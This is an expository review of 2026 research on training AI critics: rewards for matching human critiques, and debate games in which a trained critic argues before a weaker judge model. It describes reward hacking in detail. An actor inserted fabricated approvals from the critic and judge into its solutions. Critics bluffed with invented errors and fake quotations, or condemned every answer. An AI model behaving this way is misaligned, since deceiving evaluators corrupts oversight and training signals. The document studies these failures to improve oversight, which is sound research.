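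| Reward on pairs without human critiques | Qwen-based critic, 7B | Llama-based critic, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Choice only | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| With a fixed meta reward model | 54.9% | 62.7% |
| With an updated meta reward model | 55.5% | 63.6% |

Updating added less than a point in each case. Updating more aggressively brought the first critic down to 54.1%, below the fixed version. Because the meta reward model learns from the overlap score, updates can help it recognize a new habit that the score already penalizes, but not one that the score rewards by mistake, such as repetition.

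### How much the critics improved

In the main comparison, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter critic with and without the overlap reward. The paper reports an average accuracy over seven benchmarks of 64.8% with the reward and 61.6% without it, a gain of 3.2 points. But the seven scores it lists for the full method average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points. With the same correction, removing the rule about wrong choices lowers the average accuracy by 0.6 points instead of 2.0.

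In an independent comparison, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, retrained the method on two other models, with human critiques for 12,000 of 60,000 pairs, and found almost no gain from the overlap reward. On one model, average accuracy was 66.25% with the overlap reward and 65.93% with the choice reward alone. On the other, it was 67.21% with the overlap reward and 67.44% with the choice reward alone. Although they were testing the method as a rival to their own, these results and the corrected average suggest that the overlap reward does little to make choices more accurate.

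It seems to improve the critiques more. The Alibaba team found 4,436 different adjectives and verbs in critiques from the critic with the overlap reward, compared with 1,633 from the critic without it. Words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" became more common, while "comprehensive" and "clear" became less common. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, adding the reward for matching reasons reduced one-sided praise to 0.05% of reasons.

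The Alibaba team also tested whether the critiques were useful. The critic trained with the overlap reward picked the two best of several answers, and each critic wrote a critique of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote a new answer, with instructions to change only what the critique mentioned. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming problems, 87.2% of the new programs were correct with the overlap-trained critic's critiques and 82.3% with the other critic's, a difference of eight problems. The gap was wider when each critic chose one of eight programs, without revision. The overlap-trained critic chose a correct program 86.0% of the time, and the other critic 75.0%.

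### Faults that the human critic missed

A reward for matching people treats a real fault that the person overlooked the same as an invented one. Suppose the person made two core points about an answer, and the critic makes both and also finds four other real, serious faults. Its precision is 2/6 and its F1 is exactly 0.5, so it gets no bonus. If it had made only the two matching points, it would have earned the full bonus. This training rewards a critic for stopping where people usually stop, and for repeating their mistakes when it can predict them.

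This matters most where critics already find faults better than people do. OpenAI's contractors caught far fewer planted bugs than CriticGPT did, so a reward for matching the contractors' reviews could have penalized CriticGPT for reporting bugs they missed. It matters less when the critic only has to choose between two answers, because one or two decisive reasons are enough.

Lai and colleagues concede that strict matching could penalize valid alternative reasons. They think this is rare, because the strongest models' reasons match the references most of the time. But Gemini 3 Pro wrote those references and judged the matches, so some of the agreement may reflect tendencies that strong models share. Wang and colleagues used reasons written by people, and even the best models matched only about 40% of them. They treat the rest as room for improvement, though the models may have listed equally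 good reasons in place of some of the human ones.

One remedy is to stop penalizing extra claims, but this can bring back the long lists. Wang and colleagues score a critic's reasons by average precision, which rewards it for putting the reasons that match a person's first. Suppose the person gave two reasons and the critic gives twenty, including both of those. The critic earns the full score if the two matches come first and 0.08 if they come last. Reasons are matched one-to-one, so the critic can't earn extra credit by repeating a point or making one broad complaint that covers several. The researchers limited critics to five reasons during testing but set no limit during training.

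Li and colleagues use a rubric of one to five points for each pair of answers, written by a model that first learned from human critiques. Another model labels each point as matched, missing or misstated in the critique. If *m*, *u* and *e* are the numbers of points with each label, the score is

2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*).

The formula has no term for claims outside the rubric, so the critic loses no reward for reporting a fault that people missed or for inventing one. With a two-point rubric, the list of twenty points would get a perfect score. The critic's instructions ask for a concise analysis, and its critiques were about as long as those from other methods, so there is no sign that it learned to list everything. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not rule out reward hacking.

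*Eat Your Precision* takes a more promising approach to scoring answers, defining precision as the share of an answer's content that is both necessary and factually correct. A critic scored this way could earn credit for any real and important fault, even if no person had mentioned it. But a reliable checker is hard to find. In the Alibaba team's test, judging critiques directly was the least accurate method with both models, which is why the team turned to human critiques.

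*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) treats human reviews as the gold standard. It rewards an AI peer reviewer for writing reviews that resemble them and penalizes reviews that are too short or too long. The length penalty limits padding, but rewarding resemblance gives the model little reason to report a flaw that human reviewers overlooked.

*ActReview* (2026) builds a separate rubric for each weakness in a paper, because a generic one might reward any request for "additional experiments", even one that doesn't specify which experiment is missing. Each rubric draws on a strong language model's review as well as a human-written or similar reference, so it can include faults that the human reviewer did not mention.

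## Critics that argue before a weaker judge, 2026: long arguments, bluffs and word limits

In the arrangement researchers call debate, a critic earns its reward by persuading a judge that reads both the answer and the critique. In these experiments the judge is another language model, usually a weaker one. It can give the critic credit for finding a fault that people missed, without needing a human critique or a known solution. But the critic may be able to win over the judge with rhetoric, whereas RLAC's critic had to satisfy an outside validator, such as a running program.

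The researchers choose a weak judge because developers may have to rely on people or older models to supervise more capable systems. These experiments test whether a strong critic can help with that supervision.

### The rules of the game

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one Google DeepMind model to play both sides of such a game. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's judgments supply the reward. A round goes like this:

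1. Alice, the actor, reads a mathematics problem and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob, the critic, reads the problem and Alice's solution and writes a critique.
3. The judge reads all of this and votes on whether Alice's final answer is correct. It votes eight times independently, and *r* is the share of votes for Alice.
4. Alice earns *r* and Bob earns 1 − *r*. Training updates the model that plays them both, while the judge stays frozen.

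Alice and Bob each reason privately, and the judge sees only their finished texts. If Alice gets six votes out of eight, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, so Bob gains whatever Alice loses.

Bob's reward doesn't depend on whether his critique is true. Suppose Alice's answer is right. If Bob confirms it, she probably gets all eight votes and he earns nothing. If he invents an error that wins him one vote, he earns 0.125, and if it wins none, he does no worse than by conceding. Conceding would be his best move only if every possible objection would win him fewer votes than endorsing her answer. By contrast, a critic scored on its verdict earns the full reward for approving a right answer.

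In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie, and compare him to a lawyer who argues one side as forcefully as possible, whatever the facts. After training they keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob's critiques matter only as a way to improve her answers. In debate theory, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) doesn't require an honest opponent either. It counts a game as successful if the first player answers almost all questions correctly at every equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone.

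### Training with and without Bob

A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both Alice and Bob, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The problems resembled AIME competition problems, and the team held back half of them for testing. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-back problems. Alice started slightly below that and soon passed it.

The team compared debate with two other ways of training Alice. In the first, she argued before the judge without Bob. In the second, she earned reward for matching the known answers, which the other runs used only to measure progress.

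| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems | Lower end of 95% interval | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and the judge | 72.6% | 71.7% | Fell |
| Alice, Bob and the judge | 74.7% | 73.7% | Held steady |
| Known answers | 77.3% | 75.9% | Levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. The gain is only two points, and Kenton and colleagues warn that their statistics make it look more certain than it is, because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. The figures combine three runs without Bob and four with him, but there was only one run with known answers.

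The last column matters more. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models. On a task without known answers, a developer couldn't tell when to stop training. Training with Bob took longer to reach its peak, but stopping late did little harm.

To find out whether the judge was still telling right answers from wrong ones, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

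MCC = (*TP* · *TN* − *FP* · *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

*TP* and *FN* are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and *FP* and *TN* are the same counts for wrong answers. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that ignores the answer scores about 0. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.58. If it later accepts 74 right answers and 22 wrong ones, its accuracy falls only from 85% to 77%, but its MCC drops to 0.24. The team treated a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking. The MCC declined steadily without Bob and stayed stable for much longer with him.

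Without Bob, Alice learned to write the judge's approval into her solutions. One problem asked for the number of orders in which a secretary might type the letters left after lunch. Alice answered 128 and added made-up comments from Bob and the judge, including a remark that Bob couldn't find any flaws. The judge accepted her answer, but the correct one is 704, because the last letter might already be typed or might arrive at any point in the afternoon. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of Alice's solutions contained such comments, and the judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob in the game, Alice didn't develop these habits, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

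### Why Bob needed a word limit

In preliminary experiments without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won almost every game. The team attributes this to the judge's bias toward long texts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy collapsed. The effect was far more serious than with CriticGPT, whose critiques kept some padding.

A critic that always wins leaves the actor with nothing to learn from. If Bob has cut Alice's chance of winning each vote to 1%, she loses all eight votes in 92% of games. Her right answers then almost always earn the same reward as her wrong ones.

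The team told Bob to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words and subtracted a penalty from the reward in proportion to any excess. The paper doesn't give the rate, but suppose the limit is 100 words and each extra word lowers the reward by 0.002. A critique of 150 words then loses 0.1, so the last fifty words are worth writing only if they win at least 0.8 of a vote on average. Bob's private reasoning had no such limit, so Bob could still search for errors at length.

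All three limits kept training stable and gave similar peak accuracy. At 150 words, Bob used more bold type and emphatic language and could occasionally dominate the game, though Alice's accuracy held. But a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle error to a judge that couldn't find it alone, so the judge might accept a wrong answer that a longer explanation would have exposed. Kenton and colleagues consider this a real drawback, and expect critics to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

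The team also tried allowing draws and using a fixed critic that didn't train alongside Alice. In preliminary tests, neither did better than leaving Bob out.

### What Bob learned within the limit

Early in training, Bob often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did. One of his two main strategies was to point out steps that Alice had skipped or claims she hadn't justified, which the judge found convincing. These complaints were often true, but the judge was supposed to rule only on the final answer, which can be right even when the solution skips a step. His other strategy was to nitpick the wording of the problem, such as by asking whether its numbers should be real or complex. This sometimes won him a vote or two but seldom a majority.

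Some of Bob's critiques were very good. One problem asked for the smallest possible value of an expression, and Alice based her answer on a limit that the numbers in the problem can't reach. In fewer than 100 words, Bob pointed this out and explained that the equation needs three positive solutions but has only one real solution at that limit. The judge worked through the algebra and ruled against Alice.

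Another critique was a bluff. Alice had correctly found two values of *x* and checked them both. Bob accused her of contradicting herself and of not ruling out other values, although her equation could have no others. The judge checked her work and rejected the objection. In both critiques, Bob claimed to have found "the single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from his instructions, so the phrase didn't help the judge tell the real error from the invented one.

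Bob's instructions hardly affected how he behaved after training. One version called him an honest broker, told him to confirm correct solutions and described misleading the judge as a failure of his role. Another told him to give the strongest evidence against Alice and never to suggest that she was right.

Similar tests with Alice suggest that the reward was responsible. The team told her to give a convincing but wrong final answer. Training overrode this instruction too, and she ended up solving the problems normally, with about the same peak accuracy as before. Alice can usually win most easily by being right, so the reward worked against her instruction to deceive, just as it had worked against Bob's instruction to be honest. When the team instead told Bob to mislead a weakened judge, he kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training.

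### Bluffs before a weakened judge

To weaken the judge, the team switched off its private reasoning and limited its explanations to fewer than fifty words. The judge was then unlikely to solve the problems without help. Bob relied mostly on bluffs, and the judge often believed him. He made up quotations from Alice's solution, falsely said that she had misread the problem, and used capital letters for emphasis. Almost all his valid objections were about numbers or expressions that Alice had copied incorrectly.

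A text search would catch a made-up quotation, just as RLAC checked that the claim its critic objected to appeared in the biography. A false description of Alice's reasoning would be harder to catch automatically.

The team then gave Alice a rebuttal, which let her answer Bob before the judge voted, though her written solution still decided the case. With the weakened judge, the rebuttal improved the judge's MCC and Alice's accuracy, bringing her accuracy close to its level with the normal judge and no rebuttal. In one example, Bob only hedged, asking the judge to look carefully at Alice's use of a derivative without naming any fault in it. Alice replied that the calculation was standard and correct, and the judge sided with her.

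With the rebuttal, Alice also began using bold type and capital letters and accused Bob of misconduct, but the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics. In preliminary tests, a rebuttal gave no advantage with the normal judge, probably because that judge was already performing well.

### Ability and incentive

Bob's reward stopped improving after about a quarter of the main training run. To find out whether Bob could do better, the team froze Alice and trained only Bob, using the known answers in two ways.

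| Training | What earns reward if Alice is right | What earns reward if Alice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary game | Votes against Alice | Votes against Alice |
| Bob as classifier | Bob approves | Bob objects |
| Bob as honest persuader | The judge approves | The judge rejects |

When trained as a classifier, Bob learned to tell right answers from wrong ones reasonably well, including on new problems. The starting model could therefore learn to do this, so inability alone can't explain why Bob stopped conceding in the ordinary game. In that game, Bob had no incentive to use the ability, or even to develop it.

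Bob improved only slowly as an honest persuader. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from or that the judge may have stuck to its first opinion. They didn't examine the critiques closely enough to decide between these explanations.

Another possible reason is that the ordinary game rewards the same habit on every problem, while an honest persuader must first work out who is right and then find an argument that the judge will accept. Suppose Bob adopts an alarming tone that lowers the chance of a vote for Alice by 20 percentage points, whether she is right or wrong. In the ordinary game, this raises his average reward by 0.20. If 75% of Alice's answers are right, the same tone lowers an honest persuader's average reward by 0.75 × 0.20 − 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.10.

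These tricks also transfer easily to new problems. The team found that gains in Alice's reward carried over better when the reward came from a judge than when it was based on known answers. They suggest a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific.

Making Bob a good critic would therefore require both a different incentive and a judge that can recognize a good critique.

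### A solver that improved while the judge got worse

In a concurrent experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss at length, researchers trained an open Qwen model to solve problems from the MATH collection and to criticize the solutions, with a smaller Llama model as the main judge. The solver's accuracy rose more than it did without a critic. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a version with two critiques, the critic learned to call the solution correct in the first and attack it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply.

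The solver still improved, which is possible as long as right answers earn more than wrong ones. Suppose 75% of its answers are right. Without a critic, the judge accepts 95% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones. With a harsh critic, it accepts 40% and 10%. The judge's accuracy falls from 78% to 53%, but the solver's advantage from being right grows from 0.20 to 0.30.

The two teams give different explanations for why their results differ. Kenton and colleagues point to the other team's easier problems. The Qwen model could already solve and judge most of them, so the other team shortened the model's reasoning to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, and their players still had a lot to learn about both solving and criticizing. The other team attributes its result to the rules of the game, which let the critic speak last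 and give it no reason to be honest. That team saw the same behaviour with a stronger judge, though it developed more slowly, and expects it with other models and tasks.

The rules seem to explain the critic's behaviour better, because Kenton and colleagues' Bob also dominated when he had no word limit. The Qwen critic could write several hundred words per turn, while Bob could write at most 150 in the main experiment. Speaking last can't be the whole explanation, since Bob also spoke last in the version without a rebuttal.

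The teams also measured the judge differently. The Qwen team used accuracy, while Kenton and colleagues used MCC, which is less sensitive to a judge becoming stricter on all answers. In the example above, accuracy drops by 25 points but MCC only falls from 0.29 to 0.28. So MCC can stay stable even when a critic gets many correct answers rejected.

### When a judge can use a critic

Some judges don't benefit from a critic, even one with no training in persuasion. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models without training any of them. The stronger model in each pair solved a problem and defended its solution, with or without a critic played by the same model. The critic was free to agree with the solution. The weaker model then judged it.

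The problems came from programming contests and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which a solver infers a rule from examples of colored grids. The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's score, which is an average of F1 for right and wrong solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Change in score (points) | Checked without critic | Checked with critic |
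|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Both conditions held for the first three pairs and failed for the other two, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The gain also depends on the instructions, and the first pair's fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt.

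The second condition fits the behaviour of DeepMind's weakened judge, which had little room to check anything and accepted Bob's bluffs. A pair of models that meets the first condition before training may stop meeting it afterwards. The untrained critics mostly erred by approving wrong solutions and seldom invented objections to right ones. But if a critic learns always to object, the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objects and has to rely entirely on the details of each objection.

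Rebuttals made almost no difference in these tests. In the pairs that benefited from a critic, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. Rebuttals did help Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge, but its critic had learned to bluff, so the rebuttals had more to correct.

### Is it worth training the critic?

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried a cheaper way to study critics that argue before a weaker judge. Instead of training models to write solutions and critiques, it generated 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then had a weaker judge estimate the chance that each solution was right. To imitate training, it chose the solutions that the judge rated highest and the critiques that lowered the judge's estimate most. Even this method cost about $500 per question with rebuttals included, so the main tests covered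 only 28 questions in programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs.

Without a critic, choosing the judge's favourite programs made accuracy worse. Adding an ordinary critic fixed this. Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference on any of the three kinds of question. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's estimates over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the harshest critique added little in most settings. Much of a critic's value may therefore come from giving the judge several looks at a solution.

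Selection did help on half of the ten programming questions, where the critic could sometimes find an input that made the program fail. One question asked how many steps a random walk needs, on average, to visit every point of a network with *N* arms of length *M*. The program used the wrong formula, *N* · *M* · (*N* · *M* + *N* − 1). In one critique, the critic tried several small cases and found no disagreement, but insisted that the formula must fail somewhere. The judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being right. In another, the critic objected that with two arms of length one the answer is 4, while the formula gives 6, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

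Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, but the right answer is 5. The first step reaches the end of one arm, and the walk then takes four more steps on average to reach the other. The critique was right that the formula fails there, but it gave a false figure as proof and would still have earned full marks under Bob's reward.

These results seem to conflict with DeepMind's, where a fixed critic was no better than none. Arcadia Alignment suggests this may be because training the critic matters only once the actor has learned to exploit a fixed one. Choosing among existing solutions doesn't push the actor that far. It also can't reveal tricks that work on every question, because it treats each question separately. The critics also had no private reasoning, so they often raised several false objections before a real one, which may have made the judge distrust them. The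 null result is a reason to test a fixed critic first, but it is weak evidence of how a critic would behave after a long training run.

Rebuttals had mixed effects here as well. They improved accuracy on the programs and puzzles but lowered it on the formal proofs.

### A better solver and an unreliable critic

The results give good reason for optimism about using debate to train solvers. Debate prevented the decline in accuracy seen when Alice faced the judge alone, and it did so without using the known answers as a reward. Users never read Bob's critiques, so his bluffs matter only if they spoil the signal that Alice learns from, which they mostly didn't do under a word limit.

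That success may be hard to repeat on other tasks. The team could see that the limits worked because they knew the answers to the problems. A developer training a model to design experiments or write essays may have no answers to check against. The developer could still notice a critic that won every game, but one that misled the judge only some of the time would be harder to spot. Plausible falsehoods may also be harder to refute in an essay than in a calculation.

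People may be better judges than small models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific developments, in turns of at most 100 words. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, although about half of them had started with a false belief about the subject. Hearing from only one advocate didn't help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Nobody had trained these debaters to win, so people might do worse against a critic like Bob.

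Alice and Bob also share the same weights. The developers discard Bob's critiques, but half of the training went into making the user-facing model better at playing Bob. Kenton and colleagues mention that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning, and that separate models would take twice the memory. They don't test whether learning to bluff as Bob makes the model less honest elsewhere.

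Anyone who wants to use the critic itself has much less reason for optimism. Bob would nearly always object to a correct solution, and would state the objection as confidently as a valid one. The classifier experiment suggests that rewarding correct verdicts would make the same model a more useful reviewer, at least where the answers are known.

A different game might reward both players for honesty. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a game in which the first player breaks a claim into smaller claims. The paper proves that each player's best strategy is to follow the rules honestly and correctly, whatever the other does. This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the 2025 theory allowed dishonesty on a small fraction of them. The proof assumes idealized players, so it doesn't show what a language model would learn from playing the game before a judge that makes mistakes.
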